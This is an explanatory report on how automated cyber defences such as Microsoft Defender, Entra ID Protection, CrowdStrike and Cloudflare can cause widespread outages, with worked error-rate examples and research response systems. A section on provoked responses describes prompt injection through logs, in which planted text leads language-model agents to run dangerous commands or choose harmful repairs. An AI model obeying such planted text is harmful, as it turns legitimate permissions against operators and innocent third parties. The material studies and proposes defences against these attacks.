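# Systemic risk from automated cyber-defence responses

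## What automated cyber defences do and when a failure is systemic

On 2 September 2026, Microsoft's Safe Links, which checks web links in office email and chat, classed ordinary Google Search links as malicious and blocked them for about seven and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. The false alerts also filled the dashboards that security staff use to watch for real attacks, according to Pixel Magazine's *Microsoft Defender está a bloquear links de pesquisa Google legítimos* (2026).

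An automated cyber defence is software that monitors computers, accounts and networks for signs of attack and acts on what it finds. Safe Links is one example. An automated response is a defensive action, such as blocking traffic or locking an account, that the software takes without a person approving that particular action. People choose the product, set its limits beforehand and can usually undo its actions.

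Organisations accept this arrangement because attacks are so fast and numerous. Ko (2020) noted in *Cyber Autonomy* that one testing institute was registering over 350,000 new malicious or unwanted programs every day, far more than trained staff could examine. Ideally, a defence would not disturb normal operation, but Ko pointed out that this is difficult for power stations, emergency services and round-the-clock factories, which rely on software that has complex dependencies and that nobody can safely switch off at short notice. Most mistaken responses affect only the organisation that runs the defence, but some spread much further, through software that many organisations share or through the links between them.

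### The response loop

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes automated defence as a cycle of sensing, thinking, acting and learning. In a commercial product the cycle has five steps: collect signals, classify them, decide, act and check the result. Microsoft has published timings for one pass through the cycle during an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company that uses Microsoft's Defender security products.

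Sensors on laptops, email systems, user accounts and cloud services send records to a central service. Detectors then classify the activity using fixed rules or trained models. At QNET, a user opened a malicious file, which started a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse to fetch code from the web. Two detection engines both raised alerts at 09:23:20. A detector can also mistake a harmless event for an attack, which is called a false positive.

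The decision took longest, at 102 seconds. In that time the software combined the alerts, found that the trouble was on one machine with no sign of spreading, and selected isolation as the action most likely to stop it. It began isolating the machine 14 seconds later, and after another 12 seconds the machine had lost all its network connections except the one to Defender. The whole sequence took 128 seconds, and no analyst took part.

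QNET's analyst checked the response only after the machine was offline, using a record of each step. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that isolation ends automatically after a time limit if nobody intervenes, and that staff can release a user or device earlier from the incident's page. An analyst who approved each action could first ask whether anyone depended on the machine, but an automated system can take that into account only if somebody entered the information in advance. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular users, devices and addresses from automatic containment, but its documentation advises against doing so because each exemption gives attackers more opportunity to act.

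The same documentation gives a confidence of 99% or higher for containment actions. This figure refers to precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. If it holds, at most about one containment in a hundred is a response to harmless activity. It does not measure how much damage a mistaken containment does or whether many happen at once.

### What each action can reach

The blast radius of an action or fault is the set of systems it can affect. It varies widely among common defensive actions and often extends to systems outside the organisation.

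| Action | What the software changes | Who outside the organisation can feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Drops traffic to or from an internet address or website | Everyone who shares that address, since mobile networks and hosting companies put many customers behind one |
| Isolate a machine | Cuts a computer's connections, except to the security service | Customers and partners who use whatever the computer runs; for an office laptop, usually nobody |
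| Lock an account | Stops a user from logging in | Contractors and partner firms, and outside services that accept the same login |
| Revoke a credential | Cancels a key, certificate or token with which programs prove their identity | Every outside program that presents or relies on it |
| Reroute traffic | Sends data along another path, often through a filter | Networks on the new path, which must carry the extra load |
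| Push detection content | Replaces the rules, signatures, model features and settings that tell a product what to look for | Every customer that receives the same content |
| Patch | Changes program code to close a security hole | Users of the patched service, and every customer if the vendor issues the patch |

Design choices can limit how far an action reaches. Microsoft's automatic isolation, for example, currently covers workstations, which rarely serve outsiders. Account locks can extend across systems. When a company keeps its user accounts on its own servers and copies them to Microsoft's cloud directory, Defender disables the account in both places. Blocking and rerouting affect outsiders most directly, and Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that an automatic block may affect another operator before anyone has told that operator about it. Patches can do damage even when the security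 hole is real. Forlini (2026) reported in *A failure of implementation* that some hurried patches had caused system failures.

### Playbooks, adaptive systems and agents

Automated defences also differ in how much of their response is fixed in advance. A playbook is a scripted response that runs when set conditions are met. Ko gives the examples of responses to a flood of traffic and to an unknown source probing a network for openings. Someone who reads a playbook can work out what it will do, but not always what the consequences will be.

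Adaptive systems adjust their response to the situation. Microsoft's predictive shielding, for instance, restricts users and devices that an attacker has not yet reached. According to Microsoft, it compares the activity of a current attack with a map of the organisation's machines, accounts and permissions, predicts where the attacker will go next, and closes that path. At a large educational institution, an attacker tried to spread ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, through the Windows mechanism that pushes settings to many machines at once. Microsoft Defender hardened 700 devices against it before the ransomware arrived, and Microsoft (2026) reports that Defender blocked about 97% of the attempted encryption. Had the prediction been wrong, Defender would have changed settings on 700 devices unnecessarily.

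Agents have the most freedom. Yazdinejad and colleagues reserve the term "agentic" for defences that choose among several responses according to context and act without a person authorising each action, within limits that designers set beforehand. They judge that fully agentic defence remains largely conceptual or at an early stage, and that most real deployments, above all in critical infrastructure, work under tight rules and human oversight. The QNET incident doesn't fit that judgement neatly. Defender selected isolation over other possible actions and carried it out without anyone's approval, which already meets much of the definition, although it had few actions to choose from and the one it chose was a fixed playbook. The difference between adaptive systems and agents is therefore a matter of degree, and products are gradually becoming agents as individual actions are automated.

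### What runs without approval in 2026

Microsoft's documentation gives the fullest list of automated responses. Defender can, without human approval, cut a suspicious device off from the rest of the network, block the addresses of devices it does not manage, suspend an account, or "contain" a user. Containing a user, which Microsoft describes as on by default, leaves the account active but stops it from reaching protected machines. Several of the stronger or wider-reaching actions were still in preview, meaning customers could use them before their full release. These included the isolation that QNET used and the extension of automatic disruption to accounts held with two outside providers, Okta and Amazon Web Services. In predictive shielding, user containment is fully released, but device hardening is in preview.

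Vendors have been more cautious with products built on language-model agents. Microsoft opened Project Perception in public preview on 3 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026). Its "red" agents probe for weaknesses, "blue" agents investigate and "green" agents repair. Microsoft's *Project Perception* says that a human must approve every high-impact action. Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, observed that the product's value lies in autonomous action, which is where Microsoft has kept a person in the loop for now. United Nations University has cautioned that a good benchmark score does not show that such a system can avoid false positives or safely repair machines in live use.

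CrowdStrike, another large security vendor, says that its assistant, Charlotte AI, takes no automated response actions by default and that security teams decide which actions can run without approval. Customers can set each workflow anywhere between human approval and what CrowdStrike calls "fully autonomous execution". The default is therefore weak evidence of how many customers have enabled automated responses.

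The newest agents mostly need a person's approval before they act, while older, less flexible systems already lock accounts and disconnect computers automatically. Whether a person should approve such actions is a separate question, as much about authority and liability as about speed.

### What makes a failure systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a disturbance impairs a large part of a connected system, not only the part where it began. The definition depends on which system is meant, and institutions choose different ones. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) compared several. The US cybersecurity agency CISA looks at functions critical to the United States, such as the water supply, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) looks at incidents in finance that could damage the wider economy. Many insurers call a cyber risk systemic when losses are so large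 and so correlated that they cannot insure it. An outage can therefore be systemic for a country's hospitals but have little effect on its banks.

"A large part" also needs a threshold. *The making of a cyber crash* (Ros, 2020), an ESRB paper, provides one by dividing an incident into four phases. The first is the context, or the circumstances in which the incident arises, and the second is the shock, or the immediate damage. In the third, amplification, the shock grows and spreads through the system. The fourth, the systemic event, begins when the system can no longer absorb the shock. Ros concluded that near-systemic cyber incidents had occurred, but that a systemic event in finance would probably have to disrupt confidence or the flow of money as well as computers.

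Automatic responses can amplify a failure. Forscey and colleagues recount how a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres on 4 October 2021, and how the servers that the rest of the internet uses to find Facebook responded by withdrawing their own routing announcements. Those servers were not a security product, but automated cyber defences can fail in the same way, when a programmed precaution responds wrongly to a fault and makes it worse.

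Whether the Safe Links error counts as systemic depends on the threshold. It reached users in many companies at once, which would satisfy the loosest insurance definitions, but it falls far short of Ros's test. Microsoft filed it as an "advisory", which suggests a fairly contained incident, though its full scope is unknown.

### Why an average error rate is not enough

Insurers have reason to sort cyber risks by how losses occur together, because a premium that covers scattered claims may not cover simultaneous ones. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three types of cyber risk.

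- Idiosyncratic risk strikes one firm independently of the others. A badly written playbook that locks a single company's payroll staff out of their accounts is an example.
- Systematic risk comes from something firms have in common, such as the same software. The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows machines around the world in July 2024 belongs here, as does the bad file of bot-detection features behind Cloudflare's outage in November 2025.
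- Systemic risk, in their narrower sense, comes from contagion between connected firms or from strategic interaction between them. NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017 from Ukrainian tax software to international corporations, is an example.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how shared errors differ from independent ones. Suppose 10,000 organisations each have a 1% chance on any day of a harmful false positive. If the errors are independent, about 100 organisations suffer one each day, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or roughly 10, so a day with 200 would be extremely unlikely. Now suppose that all 10,000 rely on one detector, which errs for all of them on one day in a hundred. Each organisation's own risk is still 1%, so none could tell the two cases apart from its own records. The average is also still 100 a day, but the standard deviation is about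 995, because all 10,000 fail on the bad day and none fail on the other days.

### Three routes from a local error to a wide failure

In a common-mode failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, update or model. Awiszus and colleagues would classify this as systematic risk, but it can meet the broader definition of systemic risk as readily as a failure that spreads. Contagion is the spread of failure from one system to another through a link between them. Feedback occurs when the effects of a response return to the defence as new signals or extra load and trigger more of the same response.

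The vocabulary is confusing because fields use the same words differently. Forscey and colleagues use "contagion" for identical copies of a component failing together (common-mode failure) and "chain reaction" for failure that spreads along dependencies.

In a hypothetical network of twelve hospitals, one false alarm could take each route. Every night a program tidies the pharmacy database, rewriting thousands of files within minutes, much as ransomware does. A detection update misclassifies the program as ransomware, and the automated response isolates the pharmacy server.

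In the common-mode version, all twelve hospitals run the same pharmacy program and receive the same detection content overnight. Twelve servers go offline within minutes of one another, which can happen even if the hospitals are not connected.

For contagion, suppose that only one hospital has received the new content, but its server also holds the allergy records that the other eleven check before dispensing a drug. If the defence there makes the server unavailable, pharmacists at the other eleven have to telephone for each record and queues form, even though their own computers are healthy and their own defences have raised no alarm and taken no action.

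Feedback can also begin in that single hospital. Ward computers that have lost their connection to the pharmacy server try to log in again every few seconds, and the defence classifies the surge of failed logins as password guessing and locks the accounts. Nurses then log in on colleagues' computers, which resembles the use of stolen passwords, so more accounts lock. Even if someone has released the pharmacy server by then, the locked accounts keep producing failed logins, which trigger more locks.

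These failures need different remedies. Cutting the connections between the hospitals would contain the contagion, but the hospitals would lose their shared records, and it would not help if all twelve had received the same faulty content. Running different security products at different sites would limit the common-mode failure, but the eleven pharmacies would still depend on one server. Withdrawing the faulty detection content is the obvious repair in every version, but it would not by itself unlock the nurses' accounts.

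## How a detection error becomes a harmful action

The hospital example needed only one false alarm. In practice, even a very accurate detector can raise thousands in a day, because nearly everything it examines is harmless.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's sensors record 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are right, even though it classifies 99.9% of all events correctly.

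In general, let p be the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), d the share of malicious events that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless events that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With p at one in 100,000, the false-positive rate f matters far more than d. Perfect detection would add one true alarm a day, while halving f would remove 5,000 false ones. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for intrusion detection. According to the survey, the problem is still a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later, in which analysts facing too many alarms respond less well to all of them.

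*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar imbalance in 115 million network alerts from a working security centre, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA's nine security staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2022, and only about 0.01% of the alerts related to attacks that succeeded. The share that would have justified blocking the sender was higher, because at least 27% came from real attacks that failed.

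Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might flag a vulnerable version of Java that an organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. A more accurate detector would still raise this alert because it would lack information about the organisation. The centre also could not simply make its rules stricter, because the network alerts already missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

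### When an alarm triggers an action

If an alarm only opens a ticket, a mistake wastes some of an analyst's time. The team's speed also limits the damage, since a team that can investigate 200 alarms a day cannot wrongly block more than 200 addresses a day. If every alarm triggers a block, the company in the example blocks about 10,000 harmless sources a day. If each block lasts an hour, about 420 would be in force at any moment, and only four of them would be justified.

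Organisations therefore automate selectively. Since 2020, the NCSA has used a router that blocks addresses automatically, but only for a subset of alerts. The choice of subset matters because some detection rules are much noisier than others. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined about 290,000 rules at one security centre. The centre treated about 9,000 of them as informational, some because they raised so many false alarms. Of the others, only 791 triggered during the study, and a minority of those caused much of the unnecessary work. A centre can avoid many mistakes by letting only its quieter rules start automatic actions.

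Language-model agents can now investigate an alarm before any response begins. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cloud incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks but also classed 85 of the 319 harmless cases as attacks. It dismissed 82.7% of harmless cases about misconfigured systems, but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. These two rates are approximate, because the published rates by type do not quite match the overall figure. The researchers estimate that experienced analysts dismiss 70–80% of harmless cases, so the agent did about as well as people on this measure.

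The benchmark's main score gives nine times as much weight to catching attacks as to dismissing false alarms. Begimher and colleagues give as one reason that a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". That reasoning is fair for an agent that reports to an analyst, but not for one that can disconnect a server.

About 84% of the agent's attack verdicts on the benchmark were right, but real attacks made up 60% of the benchmark's cases. In the example company, only 1% of alarms are real. The table shows what would happen there if every alarm that passed a given check triggered an action.

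| Check before acting | Attacks acted on per day | Harmless events acted on per day | Share of actions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| An agent with the SIR-Bench error rates | 96 | about 2,700 | 3.5% |
| A second detector as good as the first, with independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| None, but the detector wrongly flags only one harmless event in ten million | 99 | 1 | 99% |

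The last row matches the precision Microsoft gives for Defender's containment actions, and it requires a false-positive rate 10,000 times lower than the original detector's. Combining evidence is an easier way to get close, and Defender combined several alerts before it isolated the machine at QNET. But the 91% in the third row depends on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes. Detectors that use the same logs or were trained on the same examples tend to be wrong about the same events.

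### Why detectors make mistakes

The calculations so far treat error rates as fixed, but actual rates vary. According to *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), how trustworthy an alert is depends on the detector's training data and model, the type of attack, the network, and whether the attack is new.

Detectors trained on past records can fail when conditions no longer resemble those records. In the doctoral thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) varied the number of simulated clients on a test network and found that the number of alerts closely followed the number of clients. Heavy traffic and busy processors can look like an attack. A detector trained during quiet weeks may therefore raise most of its false alarms on the busiest day, when a mistaken block affects the most people.

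Language models have a similar weakness with new threats. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in 2020 and which must respond to a vulnerability discovered in 2021. With current information, the model proposes measures specific to that vulnerability. Without it, the model still proposes an action, but a blunter one, which is to isolate the machine.

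Even a sound detector can receive corrupted inputs. A faulty sensor may send duplicate records or impossible values. For example, a profile of a 2013 attack on Cloudflare gave packet sizes outside the possible range. Unless designers add a check for such values, the software may process them as usual and act on the result.

A detector's confidence scores can also be wrong. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that nine in ten of the events it scores at 90% are attacks. It can easily be miscalibrated if attacks are more common in its training data than in real traffic. Suppose that developers train a model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new event a score of 99%. In the training data, evidence like this was 99 times as common among attacks as among harmless events. But in the example company's traffic, harmless events outnumber attacks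 by about 100,000 to one, so the real probability of an attack is 99 / (99 + 100,000), or about 0.1%. A playbook that isolates a machine whenever an event on it scores above 95% would still isolate this machine.

### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

In April 2025, a security precaution at Microsoft set off false alarms in many organisations, and users lost access to their accounts. The organisations all used Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and logins, so Microsoft's mistake affected them all at the same time.

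Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces the explanation Microsoft's support staff sent to customers. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, which normally hold only information about the tokens. A refresh token keeps a user logged in without a new password check, which makes a stolen one valuable. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the exposed tokens as a precaution. The invalidation inadvertently generated alerts in Entra ID Protection, which looks for signs that attackers have obtained a user's credentials. Microsoft said it had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

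Administrators saw only the consequences. On Saturday morning, a writer at Office 365 for IT Pros could not log in to the chat program Teams because Entra had flagged the account as at risk from leaked credentials. The organisation's audit log showed that an application called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April. By 05:01 it had changed the date from which the writer's refresh tokens were valid, which forced a new login.

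Administrators on Reddit suspected the new application, MACE (Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange), which distributes notices of leaked credentials. They thought it had wrongly matched users with passwords found on criminal websites. One administrator had about half a dozen blocked accounts with a second login check and no suspicious logins, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025). Others pointed out that the affected passwords were unique. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) added that even people who used no password were locked out. These reports were good evidence that the alerts were false, but did not establish their cause.

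Microsoft's explanation attributes the alerts to the token invalidation and does not mention the application. A spokesperson confirmed to TechRadar that the company had generated the alerts by mistake. Petri attributes the administrators' theory to Microsoft, but the statement it quotes does not support this. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the change in the audit log was a token invalidation and the application may have been the tool Microsoft used for it. However, Microsoft dated the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, a day after the date in the audit log.

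An alert does not lock an account by itself, but organisations can set rules that act on it, such as refusing logins from any user at high risk. They set these rules in an Entra feature called conditional access, and one administrator received an error code from it. In such cases the customer's own rule worked as intended, but the warning was false. Administrators could restore access by resetting passwords or marking users as safe, and Petri recommended first checking the time of each warning to avoid clearing a real one. When the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros checked Microsoft's service health page, it showed no problem, and the writer reset the password despite suspecting a false alarm. Microsoft said it had logged the tokens of a "small percentage of users", but did not say in its statement how many accounts were locked.

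Invalidating exposed tokens and blocking accounts with leaked credentials were each reasonable precautions. The damage occurred because the system that blocks accounts treated the token invalidation as evidence of an attack. Testing how often Entra misjudges ordinary logins would not have revealed this problem.

### How research systems choose a response

A rule that blocks every high-risk user does so regardless of the harm the block causes. Researchers have built systems that take this harm into account. These systems use a description of the network's state, a set of possible actions, and a reward or penalty that measures how good the outcome is.

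In one of Hammar's experiments, the defender cannot directly observe whether an intrusion has begun, so the software estimates the probability from security alerts and login attempts, updating it every 30 seconds. It can keep waiting or take up to three increasingly severe steps: revoke user certificates, block addresses that have caused alerts, and finally close the gateway to all incoming traffic. The objective is to keep the service running until an intrusion begins and then to stop the intrusion quickly.

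Hammar proved that, under certain assumptions, the best strategy is for the software to take each step when the probability of an intrusion passes that step's threshold. In this strategy, the threshold for the last step, closing the gateway, is at least as high as those for earlier steps, such as revoking certificates.

Hammar trained the system in simulation and tested it on a virtual copy of a company network against three scripted attackers. It stopped nearly all intrusions, rarely acted before one had begun, and did far better than a rule that responded to every alert. It responded prematurely more often against the two more skilled attackers, whose actions caused fewer alerts.

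The language-model system of Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu describes the state of a recovery with six yes-or-no questions: whether the response has contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, closed the security hole and restored the service. An action can be anything the model can express in words, and the system tries to minimise the number of steps until all six answers are yes. At each step the model proposes three actions, predicts how the recovery would continue after each, and recommends the one with the shortest predicted recovery. In tests on logs from published incidents, recovery took up to 22% less time than with much larger general-purpose models. The system advises human operators and does not act by itself.

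Hammar and colleagues call an action "hallucinated" if it does not shorten the expected recovery time. This definition filters out useless actions, but not ones that harm other people. Suppose that cutting off a supplier's network would contain an attack two steps sooner but also stop the supplier's deliveries. The system would rate this action as good because its calculation leaves out the supplier's losses.

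### Whose losses count

Hammar's thesis partly accounts for outsiders, because its objective values service to clients. But it values that service from the operator's point of view, and clients appear in the model only through their effect on the alerts the defender sees. When Hammar allows the attacker to adapt, the model becomes a two-player game in which the defender's loss is the attacker's gain. Harm to a third party does not affect such a game unless the modeller adds it to the defender's objective.

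There are practical reasons for drawing the boundary so narrowly. Hammar shows that the best strategy often becomes exponentially harder to compute as the network grows, and a defender usually knows little about how other organisations depend on it. Still, leaving out those organisations' losses can change the decision.

*Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) gives a worked example in which responding to a false alarm costs the defender one minute and missing an attack costs ten minutes of downtime. If p is the true probability of an attack, acting is worthwhile when the expected loss from waiting, 10p, exceeds the expected loss from acting, 1 − p. This happens when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. (The example itself arrives at a threshold of 91%, because it also multiplies in a base rate of 1%. That is correct for a score that ignores how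 rare attacks are, but it counts their rarity twice if the score is already a true probability.)

If each mistaken response also deprives other organisations of 30 minutes of service, the loss from a false alarm rises from 1 minute to 31, and the threshold for acting rises from 9% to 31/41, or about 76%. A defender that is 50% sure of an attack should act if it counts only its own losses but wait if it counts everyone's.

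Counting harm to outsiders can also favour acting sooner, since missed attacks hurt them too. Yang and colleagues report that in November 2021 an attacker took over a server at the NCSA and used it to scan at least 250 machines elsewhere. If outsiders lost 300 minutes to each missed attack, the threshold in the example would fall again, to 31/(31 + 310), or about 9%. A defender that ignores outsiders may act too readily or too slowly, depending on whether mistaken responses or missed attacks harm them more. These research systems do not measure either harm.

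### Responses that an attacker provokes

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. If a defence blocks addresses or locks accounts in response to certain signals, someone who can forge those signals may be able to make it use its legitimate permissions to harm an innocent party.

Some earlier experiments used network defenders trained by trial and error, and assumed that the attacker already had privileged access to the target. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider without such access could mislead language-model agents that maintain computer systems. These agents read logs and other operating records, which often include text from outside users. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes these records as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025)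 reports that misleading entries led the agents to choose harmful repairs, with an average success rate of 90% against agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Human approval may not prevent this, because Pasquini and colleagues designed the false repairs to look plausible to people too. They propose a filter that removes untrusted text from the records before the agent reads them. In their tests, the filter blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

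Models vary greatly in how often they run commands planted in logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models cloud logs that contained planted commands and intercepted whatever the models tried to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When Shah told the models to investigate and report but not make repairs, the rate fell to zero for most of them, although Llama still ran the commands in 30% of trials.

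Recognising an attack did not guarantee a safe response. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the manipulation in 80% of trials but still ran at least one dangerous command in 15.6%. Even with harmless logs, Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials and Opus in nine. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in the text, without validating the method, and gave the agents more freedom than many real products have. The rates are therefore rough, but they suggest that an agent may treat an ordinary log entry as an instruction.

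Misleading logs can also suppress a response that an organisation needs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small and older model that had no power to act. Averaged across several kinds of manipulation and three tasks, manipulation succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. When the task was to advise on how to respond to an attack, the strongest defence reduced the success rate from 21% to 8%. A simulated analyst, which Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research findings, predicted a 92% success rate for one kind of manipulation that never worked on the real model in the same test, so results from one generation of models are a poor guide to the next.

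Designers can limit what a misled agent can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system in which the language model can only choose from a fixed list of actions, and separate software checks each choice and turns it into a command. The model cannot invent a destructive command, but it could still choose to isolate the wrong machine.

A deception could spread further through shared threat data. Many defences import lists of malicious addresses, and the system of Hammar and colleagues consults the Open Threat Exchange, a threat-information service, before it proposes a response. If someone planted a false entry in a widely used list, every subscriber that acted on it automatically might block the same innocent address within a short time. This remains hypothetical because the experiments with misleading logs targeted individual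 agents, not a shared source.

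## One faulty security update reaching many machines

A false entry in a shared threat list would reach every subscriber at about the same time. Security vendors distribute updates in the same way, and some updates have contained serious faults that no attacker caused. A faulty update causes a common-mode failure, in which each machine gets the same fault directly from the vendor rather than from another machine.

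A faulty security update puts a computer at risk if the computer receives the vendor's updates and runs the version of the software that the update breaks. In July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers at companies with no links to one another, while Macs with the same security product kept running.

Often the program already contains a flaw that does nothing until particular data arrives, and a later update supplies that data to every machine. The flaw behind the CrowdStrike crash had been on customers' machines for almost five months, and one behind a Cloudflare outage in December 2025 had existed for years. Millions of machines had run without trouble in the meantime, but this was weak evidence of safety because they had all received the same content and so had, in effect, repeated the same test.

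A common-mode failure can spread to systems that don't have the fault themselves. When Cloudflare's servers fail together, the websites that rely on them become unreachable, even if the websites' own computers are working.

### Why detection content skips checks

Vendors have usually released program code slowly and detection content fast. Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains that Cloudflare released new program code in stages over hours or days, first to a site that only employees used, then to one that served some non-paying customers, then to three that also served paying customers, and finally to the rest of the world. New firewall rules skipped these stages by design and reached every server within about 2.3 seconds.

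The firewall team needed this speed because attackers can copy the working demonstrations that often appear online soon after a new vulnerability is disclosed. A firewall rule protects websites whose owners have not yet patched them. The team also changed its rules 476 times in 60 days, about eight times a day. If each change had taken a day to release in stages, about eight would have been in progress at any moment, and engineers would have had to work out which one had caused the problem when something broke.

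CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a similar division. The company extensively tested its "sensor", the program on each customer's computer, and released it in stages. It sent new patterns of suspicious behaviour separately, sometimes to detect threats and sometimes only to gather data about possible new ones.

| Vendor and period | Program code | Detection content and other settings |
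|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2019 | Employees, some free customers, some paying customers, then everyone | Automated tests, then every server within seconds |
| Cloudflare, until late 2025 | Employees, then a growing share of customers, with automatic reversal if something went wrong | Bot-detection data and many settings went to the whole network within seconds |
| CrowdStrike, until July 2024 | Manual and automated tests, internal use, early adopters, then everyone; customers could stay one or two versions behind | An automatic validator, then all customers at once |

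Vendors also treated content as safer because it is data. CrowdStrike stressed that its patterns were neither code nor a kernel driver (a program that runs in the core of the operating system). But data determines which parts of a program run and with what values, so it can expose a flaw in code that has passed every test. Outside certification did not remove this risk. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that each Windows sensor goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the content current at the time. Content released later is therefore used with a certified sensor in a combination that nobody has certified.

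On 2 July 2019, a single rule caused a 27-minute outage at Cloudflare. An engineer had released the rule in "simulate" mode, in which it examined real traffic but blocked nothing, so that the team could measure its false positives. The rule contained a text pattern that made the software try a number of combinations that grew quickly with the length of the text. Graham-Cumming shows that a simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to match "x=x", but 555 steps if 20 x's follow the equals sign. Processors across the network reached almost 100% use, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic.

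Cloudflare had tested whether the rule caught attacks and let harmless requests through, but not how much processor time it used. Afterwards, the company committed to releasing firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks. Its two large outages in 2025 came from changes to other kinds of configuration, which it still released across its whole network at once.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

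Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a person rather than a program. Customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it uses to make a prediction. Because bot operators keep changing their tactics, software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every server.

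Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in permissions on the database that supplies the feature file. The database stores its data in underlying tables and presents them to users through a second set of tables. Before the change, users who listed a table's columns saw only those in the second set. At 11:05 UTC, the new permissions began to show both sets. The query that built the feature file did not specify which set to use, so it returned duplicates, and the file grew to more than 200 features.

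Cloudflare's bot-detection module accepted at most 200 features because it reserved memory for them in advance to save time. This limit had seemed ample, since only about 60 were in use. Cloudflare's figures do not quite agree, because it says the file listing the features doubled in size, which would bring 60 only to 120, still below the limit. Either the list more than tripled or the figure of 60 left out some of the rows.

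The oversized file affected the two versions of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on, differently. Cloudflare was moving customers from the old version to a new one. The new proxy detected that the file was too large but had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, customers' rules for blocking bots blocked real people, while customers whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

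The failure also spread to other Cloudflare products, including a storage service and a login service that depended on the proxy. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, stopped loading. Customers needed it to log in to Cloudflare's control panel, so most of those who were not already logged in could not change their settings to work around the outage.

Engineers at first suspected an attack, for three reasons.

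- The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, so the query sometimes ran on a part of the database that had them and sometimes on a part that did not. Every five minutes, the network could receive either a good file or a bad one.
- Cloudflare's public status page went down at the same time, although it ran on another company's systems. This was a coincidence, but some engineers thought that an attacker was targeting both.
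- Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large floods of traffic from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

Measurements from outside the company in ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) show the same fluctuation, in which a service might work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45. Introducing the permissions gradually was a sensible precaution for the database, but it did not limit the damage elsewhere, because even one updated part could produce a bad file for the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to find.

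An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers first investigated the storage service, where the errors were most obvious. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped the software from producing new files at 14:24 and installed an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. The repair was simple, and most of the delay came from finding the cause.

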